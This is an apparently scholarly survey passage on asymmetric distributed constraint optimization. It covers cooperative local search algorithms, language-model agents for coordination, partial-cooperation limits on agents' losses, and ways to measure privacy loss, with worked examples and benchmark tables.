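Grinshpoun and colleagues point out that MGM-2 does not solve the problem, since a pair of agents can lower its combined cost while raising its neighbours' costs by more. The older method of giving agents copies of their neighbours' variables makes local search even less useful, because once all the copies agree, changing any single variable incurs the penalty for a mismatch. In the two-agent table, all four outcomes become local optima, including the outcome *by*, which has a total of 13.

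### Taking the neighbours' costs into account

Grubshtein, Zivan and colleagues proposed three algorithms in which agents learn how their moves affect others (*Local search for Distributed Asymmetric Optimization*, 2010). All three require agents to reveal some of their costs.

In Asymmetric Coordinated Local Search (ACLS), an agent picks a choice that would lower its own cost, favouring larger reductions, and announces it to its neighbours before switching. Each neighbour replies with the cost it would then face. If the switch would lower the combined cost to the agent and its neighbours, the agent makes it with a fixed probability, as in DSA. A constant sets the weight given to the neighbours' costs. If it is zero, ACLS behaves much like DSA.

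This breaks the loop in the two-agent table. At ay, agent 1 proposes switching to b, which would lower its own cost by 1. Agent 2 reports that its cost would rise from 1 to 8, so agent 1 stays with a. The agents also stay at the other optimum, ax, because agent 2's move to y would not lower the total cost.

An ACLS agent never proposes a move that would raise its own cost, however much its neighbours would save. Two players who both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma would therefore never start cooperating, although two who already cooperate would continue. In *Hybrid DCOP Solvers*, van Leeuwen and Pawełczak (2020) removed this restriction and let agents propose any value. On asymmetric problems with 10 values per agent, the average final cost fell from about 26,400 to 24,700, but the agents sent about 3.5 times as many messages.

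In Minimal Constraint Sharing MGM (MCS-MGM), by contrast, agents move first, and their neighbours can respond by passing on costs. After each round, an agent checks how much a neighbour's latest move has raised its own cost. If the increase is larger than the reduction the neighbour had announced, the agent sends the neighbour its cost for the current combination of choices and counts that cost as zero from then on. The neighbour adds it to its own cost for the same combination. The transfer leaves the total cost of each combination unchanged and applies only during the search, so each agent still bears its original cost in the final outcome.

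Suppose the agents start at ax. Agent 2 moves to y, which saves it 3 and raises agent 1's cost by 3. The rise is no larger than the saving, so agent 1 does not pass its cost to agent 2. Agent 1 then moves to b and saves 1, but agent 2's cost rises by 7, so agent 2 passes its cost of 8 to agent 1. Agent 1 now counts a cost of 13 at by and 6 at ay, so it goes back to a, and neither agent moves again. MCS-MGM also ends at ay from the other three starting points, so on this table it always finds the optimum that is worse for agent 1.

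Guaranteed Convergence Asymmetric MGM (GCA-MGM) changes one condition so that an agent passes on its cost whenever a neighbour's move raises it at all. Grinshpoun and colleagues state that this algorithm always reaches a local optimum in a finite number of steps. To prove it, they suppose that the agents never stop moving. Every move that raises a neighbour's cost leads to a transfer, after which the same move cannot raise that cost again. Only finitely many costs can be transferred, so eventually no move raises a neighbour's cost. From then on, every move lowers the total cost, as in MGM with symmetric costs, so the agents must eventually stop, which contradicts the assumption.

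The proof does not account for costs being returned. If an agent passes on its cost for a combination of choices and later moves into that combination itself, its neighbour may pass the cost back, so the number of transfers needs a more careful bound. A bigger problem is that the agents can stop at an outcome that is not a local optimum. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma start by defecting, neither can lower its own cost, so neither moves and no cost is transferred. GCA-MGM stops immediately with a total cost of 18, although either player could lower the total to 16 by cooperating.

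Transfers can also cause this. If the agents in the two-agent table start at by, agent 2 moves to x. This raises agent 1's cost from 5 to 7, and agent 1 passes the 7 to agent 2, which now counts 9 at bx and 8 at by. Agent 2 therefore returns to y, where agent 1 passes it another cost of 5. It now counts 13 at by, so it goes back to x and stays. Neither agent can then lower the cost it counts, since agent 1 counts none at bx, but agent 1 could still lower the total from 9 to 7 by moving to a.

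### How well do they work?

Grinshpoun and colleagues tested the algorithms on 500 random problems of each of three types. Every problem had 200 agents with 10 values each, and each run lasted 200 rounds. In the first type, agents had about ten neighbours each, and every agent objected to 70 per cent of the value pairs in each of its constraints, at a cost of 1 per objection. The second type used random networks with about five neighbours per agent, and the third used scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many neighbours. In both of these, each agent's cost for a pair of values was zero with probability 0.35 and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. The two agents in a constraint had independent costs, so a move that suited one could easily hurt the other.

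MCS-MGM found the lowest costs on all three types of problem. On the first type, MGM-2 came second, followed by ACLS and GCA-MGM, which were about equal. GCA-MGM did better than MGM-2 on the random networks and about as well on the scale-free ones. ACLS did worse than GCA-MGM on both kinds of network, but it settled fastest on all three types. DSA did worse than MGM on the first type, although it usually does better than MGM on symmetric problems. It also gave poor results on the other two types.

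Two related tests provide exact figures. Grubshtein and colleagues used problems like those of the first type, but with 100 agents that objected to only 20 per cent of the values, and ran them for 1,000 rounds on five networks. In *CoCoA*, Van Leeuwen and Pawełczak (2017) repeated the scale-free test with 100 new problems.

| Algorithm | Average cost, 2010 test | Average cost, 2017 test | Messages, 2017 test |
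|---|---|---|---|
| MCS-MGM | 42.2 | 22,200 | 1,349,161 |
| GCA-MGM | 52.2 | – | – |
| ACLS | 56.6 | 26,550 | 153,079 |
| MGM | 61.4 | – | – |
| MGM-2 | 67 | 35,062 | 91,805 |
| DSA | – | 32,337 | 40,820 |
| Max-sum | 190.6 | 27,077 | 1,709,434 |
| CoCoA | – | 27,426 | 6,873 |

In the 2017 test, the cost with MCS-MGM was 31 per cent lower than with DSA and 16 per cent lower than with ACLS. But MCS-MGM sent almost nine times as many messages as ACLS and took a minute instead of five seconds. Fioretto and colleagues give it the same worst-case requirements as MGM, but these don't show how long it may keep searching. The comparison also favours DSA and MGM-2, because van Leeuwen and Pawełczak recorded roughly the best outcome each algorithm reached, and agents that never settle would need some way of knowing when they had reached it.

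These problems were designed to have many conflicts of interest, so the cooperative algorithms may have a smaller advantage where neighbours mostly want the same thing.

Max-sum did very badly in the 2010 test, but the newer version that van Leeuwen and Pawełczak used in 2017 came close to ACLS. This fits *Applying Max-Sum to Asymmetric Distributed Constraint Optimization*, in which Zivan, Parash and Naveh found that most versions of Max-sum, unlike local search, do about as well on asymmetric problems as on symmetric ones.

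In CoCoA, van Leeuwen and Pawełczak's algorithm, each agent chooses only once. For each value it could take, the agent asks its neighbours for the lowest cost they would each incur, then picks the value with the lowest total. If several values tie, it waits until more of its neighbours have chosen. CoCoA took 0.3 seconds on the scale-free problems, and its costs were about 3 per cent above those of ACLS. Because agents cannot change an early choice, van Leeuwen and Pawełczak expect CoCoA to do badly when many combinations are forbidden.

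The ranking was quite different in their test with 50 battery-powered sensors monitoring a shipping container. Sending measurements more often drains a sensor's battery and improves only its neighbours' estimates. CoCoA had the lowest average cost at 2,365, just ahead of MCS-MGM at 2,379. ACLS averaged 3,934, worse than MGM-2 (2,917) and even DSA (3,332), probably because an ACLS agent proposes only moves that lower its own cost, and sending more data rarely does.

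The starting choices also affect the final cost. When van Leeuwen and Pawełczak used CoCoA to choose them, the average final cost of ACLS on asymmetric problems fell from about 26,400 to 24,200. Over 200 random starts on one symmetric colouring problem, the correlation between starting and final cost was only 0.15, which gave little support to their first explanation, that a lower-cost start leads to a lower-cost finish. Their preferred explanation involves links that connect two dense clusters. Suppose the agents at both ends of such a link start out red, and most of their other neighbours are blue or green. Changing colour would remove one clash and create several, so neither agent changes. CoCoA avoids this because one of the two agents always chooses before the other. In tests with MGM-2, the benefit disappeared on denser networks, which have fewer links of this kind.

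### Language models as agents

All these algorithms need numerical costs, but people usually describe what they want in words. *Distributed Multi-Agent Coordination Using Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Mahmud, Benhamou Goldfajn and Zilberstein, 2025) compares three ways for each agent to use a language model that interprets its instructions. In the first, an ordinary program runs DSA and the model picks the best choice in each round. In the second, the models of neighbouring agents discuss a shared cost table for two rounds, and a program then runs DSA on the result. In the third, the model decides every step, including when to send messages.

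The second method addresses the asymmetry that can arise when two models read their own users' instructions separately and assign different costs to the same pair of choices, even though the problem was meant to be symmetric.

Mahmud and colleagues tested the agents on graph colouring with written instructions, on a version that showed colour preferences as charts, and on meeting scheduling. Each benchmark had ten problems, each with ten agents, 23 links and four values. They compared the agents with DSA, which used a hand-written cost table, and with a baseline that chose at random. On colouring with written instructions, the average cost was 74.9 for DSA and 161.1 for random choice.

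| Model | Model picks the moves | Models discuss costs first | Model runs the whole algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.1 | 111.5 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100.5 | 97.4 | 103.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.3 | 103.3 | 159.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 117.8 | 160.2 | 159.2 |

The discussions raised the average cost for every model except GPT-4o. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that working out a cost table is harder for models than picking a good move. But an agreed table lets the agents calculate the global cost and keep the best outcome they have seen, which agents using the first method cannot do in practice.

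GPT-4o-mini was the only model to run the algorithm almost perfectly, and it did so for only about ten rounds. After that, about 65 per cent of its decisions were correct. Its good score in the last column is partly due to the set-up, because its agents made random moves 3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for all the others, including the DSA baseline.

On meeting scheduling, GPT-4o-mini's average cost was 40.1 when it only picked the moves, compared with 48.1 for DSA. A cost below DSA's is possible because DSA is a local search, so its result is not the lowest possible cost.

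GPT-4o-mini did less well on larger problems with 50 agents. On random networks its cost was 512.6, compared with 422.5 for DSA and 849.1 for random choice. Mahmud and colleagues then trained ModernBERT, which has only 0.4 billion parameters, on 8,000 of DSA's decisions for each type of agent. Its cost was 420.2, practically the same as DSA's, but it worked well only with prompts much like those in its training data.

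Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, studied how much of an algorithm a model needs to be shown. They built on AgentsNet, a benchmark in which language-model agents receive a task and exchange messages with their neighbours, but have to devise their own method. They added guidance that ranged from descriptions of an algorithm's helper functions, through pseudocode for those functions or for the main routine, to the full pseudocode.

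The agents had three tasks, each with an easier and a harder version. In graph colouring, they had either enough colours for every agent to avoid its neighbours' colours easily, or only three. In matching, they had to pair off with neighbours until no further pair was possible (a maximal matching) or form as many pairs as they could (a maximum matching). In vertex cover, they had to select agents so that every link had a selected agent on at least one end, either with no agent that could be dropped (a minimal cover) or with as few agents as possible (a minimum cover). The experiments used 15 networks of 16 agents and three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemini-2.5 Flash.

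Gemini did best overall. The table shows its average errors when the guidance came from a simple local rule, in which agents commit in order of priority among their neighbours. Each error is reported as the logarithm of 1 plus its square. On the easier colouring task, 1.99 corresponds to two or three links with the same colour at both ends, and 0.34 to less than one.

| Task | No guidance | Helpers described | Helper pseudocode | Main pseudocode | Full pseudocode |
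|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring, enough colours | 1.99 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Colouring, three colours | 2.35 | 1.92 | 1.56 | 2.49 | 1.89 |
| Maximal matching | 1.03 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.85 | 2.61 |
| Maximum matching | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.37 | 1.85 |
| Minimal vertex cover | 2.74 | 2.21 | 3.03 | 2.34 | 3.48 |
| Minimum vertex cover | 2.90 | 2.35 | 3.29 | 2.83 | 3.68 |

Partial pseudocode did not consistently beat no guidance in Rachmut and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it did. Pseudocode for the main routine made results worse on maximal matching, and pseudocode for the helpers made them worse on both versions of vertex cover. Describing the helpers in words lowered the average error on all six tasks, though with 15 networks several of these differences are within the margin of error. The clearest effects are that results improved on the easier colouring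 task and that full pseudocode made matching worse. Guidance generally helped Llama and made little difference to Qwen.

An ordinary program following the local rule solved all the easier problems, so there is little reason to use these models instead for tasks with a precise specification. The models date from 2024 and 2025, as do those in the study by Mahmud and colleagues, and several are small, so newer models may well do better.

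On the harder tasks, Rachmut and colleagues also tried guiding the models with descriptions of an exhaustive backtracking search. Results were mixed, but giving Gemini the full pseudocode cut its error on the minimum vertex cover from 2.90 to 1.54, the best result on that task. Some Gemini agents did better than a program running the same search. The program would have found an optimum with enough time, but it was limited to the same number of message rounds as the models, and exhaustive search seldom finishes that quickly.

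## How can agents limit what they pay for the group's benefit?

Local search can lower the total cost in an asymmetric problem, but it does not prevent one agent from bearing most of that cost. The factory workers mentioned earlier would take an unpopular shift for their employer only if the cost to themselves was not too high. Grubshtein and colleagues formalise this as a rule under which agents accept any outcome that keeps their own cost within a limit and reject all others.

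### A limit measured from selfish play

The limit starts from $\mu_i$, agent $i$'s baseline cost under selfish play. Under guaranteed personal benefit, the group may choose only outcomes in which no agent pays more than its baseline. The looser rule, λ-cooperation, lets agent $i$ pay up to $\lambda_i$ more than that, so the allowed outcomes are

$$O_{\text{feasible}} = \{\, s : c_i(s) \le \mu_i + \lambda_i \ \text{ for every agent } i \,\}$$

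and the agents look for the lowest total cost among them. If every $\lambda_i$ is zero, this is guaranteed personal benefit. If every $\lambda_i$ is so large that no outcome breaks a limit, the agents are back to solving an ordinary ADCOP.

In the two-agent table with unequal costs, the baseline can be the mixed equilibrium, where agent 1's cost is 5.4 and agent 2's is about 3.33. With the same λ for both agents, the limits are as follows.

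| Outcome | Agent 1's cost minus its baseline | Agent 2's cost minus its baseline | Smallest λ that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ax** | −2.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **ay** | 0.6 | −2.33 | 0.6 |
| **bx** | 1.6 | −1.33 | 1.6 |
| **by** | −0.4 | 4.67 | 4.67 |

With λ = 0, the agents cannot agree on any single outcome, although flipping a fair coin to choose between ax and ay would leave both agents better off on average. With λ = 0.6 they can choose ay, and with λ = 0.67 they can also choose ax.

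An agent can also set its limit as a percentage above its baseline, $\mu_i(1+\lambda_i)$. Then ay needs a λ of 0.11 and ax needs 0.2. A percentage does not depend on the units in which each agent measures its costs, but an agent with a baseline of zero will accept no loss, however large its λ.

### Keeping a record, or vetoing choices

Grubshtein and colleagues propose two ways of searching. In the first, the agents run any local search they like and keep a record of the best outcome that all of them have approved. They arrange themselves in a tree. For each round, an agent adds its own cost to the totals from its children and passes the sum to its parent, along with an approval if its cost is within its limit and all its children approved. If everyone approved and the total is lower than the one on record, the root announces a new best outcome, and the agents look up what they chose in that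 round. In a tree of height $h$, they must remember their last $2h$ choices. The record starts with the baseline outcome, so the agents can always fall back on it.

This helps even when a search never settles. In the two-agent table, MGM agents cycle from by to bx, ax, ay and back to by. With λ = 0.6, agent 2 rejects by and ax, agent 1 rejects bx, and ay is recorded. With λ = 0.67, the agents reach ax first and approve it, and it stays on record because the total at ay is no lower. Raising the limit slightly therefore cuts agent 1's cost from 6 to 3 and raises agent 2's from 1 to 4.

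The drawback is that the search doesn't take the limits into account, so it may explore only outcomes that some agent rejects. The agents then end up with the baseline.

Goods-MGM lets an agent limit its cost by vetoing its neighbours' choices. The agent goes through its neighbours in numerical order and vetoes their current choices until the remaining cost is within its limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and the current choices of neighbours 1, 2 and 3 cost the agent 1, 5 and 9, a total of 15. Vetoing neighbour 1's choice leaves 14, and vetoing neighbour 2's as well leaves 9, so the agent stops there. Vetoing neighbour 3's choice alone would have been enough, but the algorithm doesn't look for the shortest list of vetoes. The agent withdraws a veto once the circumstances that led to it have changed.

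Each agent then finds its best value that no agent has vetoed and, as in MGM, moves if it would save more than any of its neighbours. An agent with no values left returns to its baseline choice and asks its neighbours to do the same. Goods-MGM can still pass through outcomes that break a limit, so it also needs the record.

Another algorithm, Asymmetric Gain Coordination (AGC), never breaks a limit. The agents start at the baseline and announce moves that would lower their own costs. Each agent then accepts one move, its own or a neighbour's, and objects to all the others. It chooses the move with the largest saving among those that keep its own cost within its limit. An agent moves only if no neighbour objects. Agents accept only one move at a time because two moves that are harmless separately could together push an agent over its limit.

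In both Goods-MGM and AGC, an agent moves only to lower its own cost, so no agent moves if the baseline is a pure Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player cooperates in the baseline, and each has a cost of 9. Mutual cooperation would lower each player's cost to 7, so even λ = 0 allows it, but neither algorithm would reach it.

Getting there one move at a time would also require one player to bear a cost of 10 for a while. Whether it agrees depends on whether it can still back out. *Partial Cooperation in Multi-agent Search* (Zivan, Grubshtein and colleagues, 2012) tested this with three versions of SyncBB, the branch-and-bound algorithm. In the first, agents could reject any complete solution. In the second, they had to commit to their choices during the search, so they avoided any choice that might take them past their limit. In the third, they also had to commit but could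 disregard outcomes they thought unlikely. The first version found the lowest totals, followed by the third and then the second. All three improved as λ increased.

### How well do the limits work?

Grubshtein and colleagues tested Goods-MGM and AGC against four algorithms that ignore the limits: MGM, MGM-2, MCS-MGM and GCA-MGM. All of them used the record where necessary. Each problem had 100 agents with 10 values each, and the results are averages over 50 problems of each type. The agents first took 100 greedy steps, each switching to whatever was best for itself, and the result served as the baseline. The algorithms then ran for another 1,900 cycles.

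On random networks with about ten neighbours per agent, Goods-MGM and AGC found much lower totals than the others at both λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8. The best recorded totals for MGM and MGM-2 went long periods without improving because at least one agent was over its limit. On networks where every agent had five neighbours, AGC did best with λ = 0.4, but MGM-2 did best with λ = 0.8. Looser limits also helped MGM and MGM-2 more than Goods-MGM on scale-free networks. An algorithm that ignores the limits loses little when most outcomes are allowed. MCS-MGM and GCA-MGM hardly benefited from looser limits or more time, since they settle quickly and then produce no new outcomes that could improve on the recorded best.

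Two details make these results harder to interpret. Grubshtein and colleagues define λ as an amount added to the baseline, but an agent choosing at random on these networks has an expected cost of about 245, so adding 0.4 would make almost no difference. They probably set the limits at 40 and 80 per cent above the baseline, which is a lot to ask of an employee. Comparing the algorithms by cycles also favours Goods-MGM, because its cycle has five steps and AGC's has three.

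People may accept a loss for one colleague that they would refuse for another. *Subjective Partial Cooperation in Multi-agent Local Search* (Eisen, Mor and Zivan, 2014) therefore gives each agent a separate limit on the loss it will accept for each neighbour, as well as an overall limit. In a test with 50 agents, a version of Goods-MGM that used the separate limits kept finding better outcomes. Ordinary Goods-MGM and two versions of MGM stopped improving after the first few rounds because they no longer reached outcomes that satisfied every limit.

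### When willingness depends on wealth

If an agent with a fixed limit is lucky and its cost falls, it will give up the whole gain for the group's benefit. With a limit of 120, an agent whose cost falls from 100 to 70 will accept an extra 50 instead of an extra 20. Ze'evi, Zivan and Lev, in *Socially Motivated Partial Cooperation in Multi-agent Local Search*, doubt that people are so generous. Drawing on research into charitable giving, they let the reference cost $\mu_i$ change during the search and compare three types of agent.

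Type 1 agents have the fixed limit. Type 2 agents lower their reference cost whenever their own cost falls from one round to the next:

$$\mu_{i,t} = \mu_{i,t-1} + \min\left\{0,\; \frac{c_i(s_t) - c_i(s_{t-1})}{1+\lambda_i}\right\}$$

The limit, $\mu_{i,t}(1+\lambda_i)$, falls by exactly as much as the cost. In the example, where λ is 0.2, the limit drops from 120 to 90, and the agent will still accept an extra cost of 20. If it then takes on 15 for the group, it has 5 left, and later reductions in its own cost do not increase this amount. Ze'evi and colleagues compare such agents to organisations with a set budget for charity.

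Type 3 agents reciprocate. If a neighbour's move lowered the agent's cost to 70, the agent's limit stays at 120 and it will accept up to 50 more. If the agent's own move lowered the cost, the limit falls to 90, as for type 2. Ze'evi and colleagues prove that, after the same history, type 1 agents are willing to give at least as much as type 3, and type 3 at least as much as type 2.

Ze'evi and colleagues also found that in Goods-MGM and AGC, agents' willingness to cooperate only keeps outcomes within the agents' limits. Within those limits, agents still act in their own interest and do not know how much harm their moves cause. To address this, they proposed SM-AGC, a version of AGC in which agents first tell each neighbour what they would like it to do. An agent can send "taboos", which name the neighbour's values that would push the sender over its limit, or votes, which either mark the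 values the sender likes or report exact costs. Each agent then picks a value at random, with higher probabilities for values that suit it and its neighbours better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that gives its own loss of 1 the same weight as the other player's saving of 3 has a reason to start cooperating, and its limit permits this if λ is at least 1/9.

Five versions of SM-AGC ran for 1,000 rounds on 50 problems of each kind. On random networks with 100 agents, all five found lower total costs than Goods-MGM and AGC for every type of agent. Goods-MGM found no allowed outcome when λ was small. Taboos helped more at λ = 0.1 than at λ = 0.8, presumably because tight limits leave few allowed outcomes and taboos steer the search towards them. On graph colouring, Goods-MGM and AGC were competitive with some versions of SM-AGC.

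The meeting-scheduling problems had 100 agents, 50 meetings and a λ of 0.1. Goods-MGM and AGC did very badly, while SM-AGC raised the baseline attendance rate of about 75 per cent by roughly 4 to 20 per cent. Simple votes for or against a time worked better here than exact costs. The reciprocating agents achieved better schedules than type 2 agents in every version, and in some versions they did better than the more generous type 1, so a group does not always do best when its members are willing to give the most.

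In *Partially Cooperative Multi-Agent Periodic Indivisible Resource Allocation*, Gabai Shlosberg and Zivan (2021) later adapted the partial-cooperation algorithms to groups that allocate indivisible resources each period.

### A game in which cooperation costs nobody anything

All these methods check the limits while the agents search. For some games, one can prove beforehand that the best solution for the group leaves no agent worse off than in the equilibrium that is worst for that agent, so every agent's cost of cooperation is zero or negative. Grubshtein and Meisels prove this for the download game described earlier, in which a user gains 0.3 by downloading the file and 1 by getting it from a neighbour.

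Any two of the eight users in their example share a link with probability 0.45, and the users know this. Suppose that users with at most two neighbours download and the rest wait. A given neighbour has six other possible links, so the probability that it has at most one of them, and therefore downloads, is

$$0.55^6 + 6 \times 0.45 \times 0.55^5 \approx 0.16$$

A user with one neighbour therefore expects to gain 0.16 by waiting, which is less than the certain 0.3 from downloading. With three neighbours, the chance that at least one downloads is 0.41, so waiting is better. With two neighbours the options are almost equal, but no user in the example has two.

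User 1's only neighbour is user 3, and user 8's only neighbour is user 6. Every other user has at least three neighbours. In equilibrium, only users 1 and 8 download. Under the cooperative solution, users 2 and 7 also download.

| Users | In equilibrium | Gain | Under cooperation | Gain | Cost of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8 | Download | 0.3 | Download | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 and 6 | Wait | 1 | Wait | 1 | 0 |
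| 2 and 7 | Wait | 0 | Download | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 4 and 5 | Wait | 0 | Wait | 1 | −1 |

The users who gain are 2, 4, 5 and 7. (Grubshtein and Meisels name user 6 instead of user 4, but user 6 already gains 1 in equilibrium.)

The ADCOP that the users' agents solve has one constraint for each user's neighbourhood, including the user. With $n$ users, a constraint costs $n^3$, or 512 here, if nobody in the neighbourhood downloads. Otherwise every member that downloads adds a charge:

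- 1 if it has few neighbours (here at most two);
- its number of neighbours, if it and all its neighbours have many;
- $n(n-1)$, or 56 here, if it has many neighbours but at least one of them has few.

The cooperative solution costs 28. Users 1 and 8 each add 1 to two constraints, and users 2 and 7 each add 3 to four constraints.

The proof has to show that nobody gains less in the optimal solution than in equilibrium. First, every neighbourhood in the optimal solution contains someone who downloads. If a neighbourhood had no downloader, one of its members could start downloading. That would remove a cost of $n^3$ and add at most $n(n-1)$ to each of at most $n$ constraints, so the total would fall by at least $n^2$, which is impossible at an optimum. Nobody therefore gains 0. Users who gained nothing in equilibrium are thus no worse off, and neither are users with few neighbours, who gained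 0.3 in equilibrium and now gain at least that.

That leaves users like 3 and 6, who have many neighbours and gained 1 because a neighbour with few links downloaded. They would lose only if they had to download. Suppose such a user, with $d$ neighbours, downloads in the optimal solution. This adds $n(n-1)$ to each of $d+1$ constraints. If the user waits instead, each neighbour may need a new source, either itself or someone with few links, and each new source adds at most $n(n-1)$ in total. Together the new sources add at most $d\,n(n-1)$, which is less than $(d+1)\,n(n-1)$, so the original solution was not optimal.

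The argument assumes an optimal solution, which local search may not find. Suppose all the agents start by waiting, and only those of users 3 and 8 switch to downloading in the first round. User 3's agent will not go back to waiting, because several neighbourhoods, including user 1's, would then have nobody who downloads. Each would add a cost of 512, and together these costs would far exceed the charges that user 3 would save. User 1's agent has no reason to start downloading while user 3 does. User 3 is stuck with a gain of 0.3, although it would have gained 1 in equilibrium. Grubshtein and Meisels mention that a simple change to MGM could preserve the guarantee, but they do not describe the change.

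A later study of such games, *A distributed cooperative approach for optimizing a family of network games* (Grubshtein and Meisels, 2011), proves that its solutions are also Pareto efficient. In some tests, up to 70 per cent of the agents gained more than in equilibrium, and none gained less.

### Where does the baseline come from?

The download game has one equilibrium of the relevant kind, so there is no doubt about what each user would get without cooperation. Most games are less convenient. The earlier symmetric example with private costs has two pure equilibria, aa and bb, and a mixed one, which costs x 6.5 and y 10.5. Under guaranteed personal benefit, the choice of baseline determines what the agents may do:

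| Baseline | Limit for x | Limit for y | Allowed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 4 | aa |
| bb | 1 | 7 | bb |
| Each agent's worst pure equilibrium | 2 | 7 | aa, bb |
| The mixed equilibrium | 6.5 | 10.5 | aa, bb |

If x expects bb, it will regard the optimum aa as a loss, while y, if it expects aa, will regard bb as a loss. The cost of cooperation avoids this dispute by using each agent's worst equilibrium as the baseline, but that guarantee may mean little to an agent that expected a better outcome.

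If there is no pure equilibrium, the agents can use a mixed one as the baseline if they can compute it. The experiments used greedy steps instead, and the result can depend on when the agents stop. In the two-agent table, greedy agents cycle through the four outcomes, so if they start at by, they are back there after 100 steps, with costs of 5 and 8. Guaranteed personal benefit then allows ax but not ay. One step later they are at bx, with costs of 7 and 2, and the rule allows ay but not ax. For meeting scheduling, greedy steps gave such poor schedules that Ze'evi and colleagues built the baseline by hand, placing the largest meetings first. An agent's limit then keeps it from doing much worse than in a reasonable schedule, which has little to do with what selfish agents would get. Agents may also lie about their baselines to get a better limit.

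Agents can improve on selfish play without predicting how it will turn out. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) consider the game of Chicken, where two players each either dare or swerve. Each may expect to dare while the other swerves, so neither would agree to a fair coin toss over who swerves. In their version, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never choose to concede, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff.

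Before playing, the two players sign a binding agreement. Each will write down "dare" or "swerve", and their answers together will determine what they actually do and who pays whom. For example, if only player 1 writes "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3.

| What they choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
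| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the strategic situation is unchanged, and the players should choose as they would have without the agreement. Neither does worse, whatever they choose, so they need not agree on a baseline. The method assumes that people would play the two games in the same way, and in some games no such improvement is possible. It also gives up part of the possible gain, since the players can still both dare.

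### Who enforces the agreement?

Even when an outcome is within everyone's limits, an agent may want to leave it, as agent 1 would at ay and agent 2 at ax. Grubshtein and colleagues suggest a tax on agents that break the agreement, set higher than what they save by breaking it. Someone would have to detect the breach and collect the tax. The alternative they suggest is trust, either in the other agents or in the system's ability to enforce the agreement. In the download game, the users give up control to their agents. In the eight-user example they would have little reason to want it back, because a user who stopped downloading would get nothing and one who started would gain 0.3 instead of 1. For games in which cooperation would leave someone worse off, Grubshtein and Meisels propose adding a mediator or changing the rules.

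Agents that care somewhat about the total payoff may need no enforcement. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) measures how much they would have to care by a game's selfishness level, the smallest share of the total payoff that each player must receive, on top of its own payoff, for an optimum to become a pure equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the level is 1/2. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 2, so half of the increase exactly offsets the loss.

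This approach needs no baseline, but it does not limit any agent's loss. In the two-agent table, the level is 1/6, because agent 1's move from ay to b lowers its own cost by 1 but raises the total by 6. An agent that counts a sixth of the total as its own therefore gains nothing by moving. Agent 1 then stays at ay with a cost of 6, more than its 5.4 under selfish play. No share of the total would make ax an equilibrium, because agent 2's move to y leaves the total unchanged.

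## How much do agents reveal about their costs while they cooperate?

An agent playing a best response needs to know only its own costs and its neighbours' current choices. An agent willing to accept a loss for the group also needs some idea of how much the others would gain. At outcome ay in the two-agent table, agent 1 knows that moving to b would save it 1, but not how much the move would cost agent 2. Agent 2 could keep agent 1 at a by objecting without giving the figure, but even the objection would reveal something about agent 2's costs.

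When costs are symmetric, an agent that moves alone can tell from its own costs how its move changes the total. But to find the global optimum, agents need information about costs elsewhere in the network, and how much they reveal about their own costs depends on the protocol.

### What can an agent keep private?

Most research on privacy in DCOPs focuses on local costs. Silaghi and Yokoo (2007), in *Distributed Constraint Reasoning*, distinguish hiding which combinations of values a constraint penalises from hiding how large the penalties are. For example, an employee might be willing to let colleagues know that Thursday morning is inconvenient, but not how inconvenient it is.

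Agents may also want to hide that a constraint or variable exists. In meeting scheduling, a constraint between two people's variables reveals that they are due to meet, and a variable reveals that its owner has something to schedule.

The values agents choose can be sensitive too. In DSA and MGM, agents tell their neighbours which values they have chosen. In the original SyncBB, each agent passed on the choices of all earlier agents, even to agents that had no use for them.

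No protocol can hide everything, because the solution itself reveals information. Suppose a scheduler checks the days in order and returns the first one that everyone can accept. If it returns Wednesday, everyone learns that somebody objected to Monday and somebody to Tuesday. Silaghi and Yokoo point out that returning a random solution reveals less than returning the first one.

### Measuring privacy loss

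Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2005), in *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)*, measure an agent's privacy by which states other agents think it could be in. In their example, agents A, B and C have to meet at either 9:00 or 4:00. Each agent is in one of four states: both times suit it, neither does, only 9:00 does, or only 4:00 does. If A starts with no idea which state B is in, and B then reveals that 4:00 suits it, A can rule out two of the four states.

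There are several reasonable ways to turn this into a number. If an observer starts with $n$ possible states and has $m$ left, three of the measures that Maheswaran and colleagues compare, scaled to run from 0 to 1, are

$$L_{\text{states}} = \frac{n-m}{n-1}, \qquad L_{\text{entropy}} = 1 - \frac{\log m}{\log n}, \qquad L_{\text{guess}} = \frac{1/m - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

$L_{\text{states}}$ counts the states that the observer has ruled out. $L_{\text{entropy}}$ uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Here A's uncertainty falls from two bits to one. $L_{\text{guess}}$ uses the observer's chance of guessing the right state, which rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

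| What A learns about B | States left | Loss by states | Loss by entropy | Loss by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether 4:00 suits B | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Whether each time suits B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

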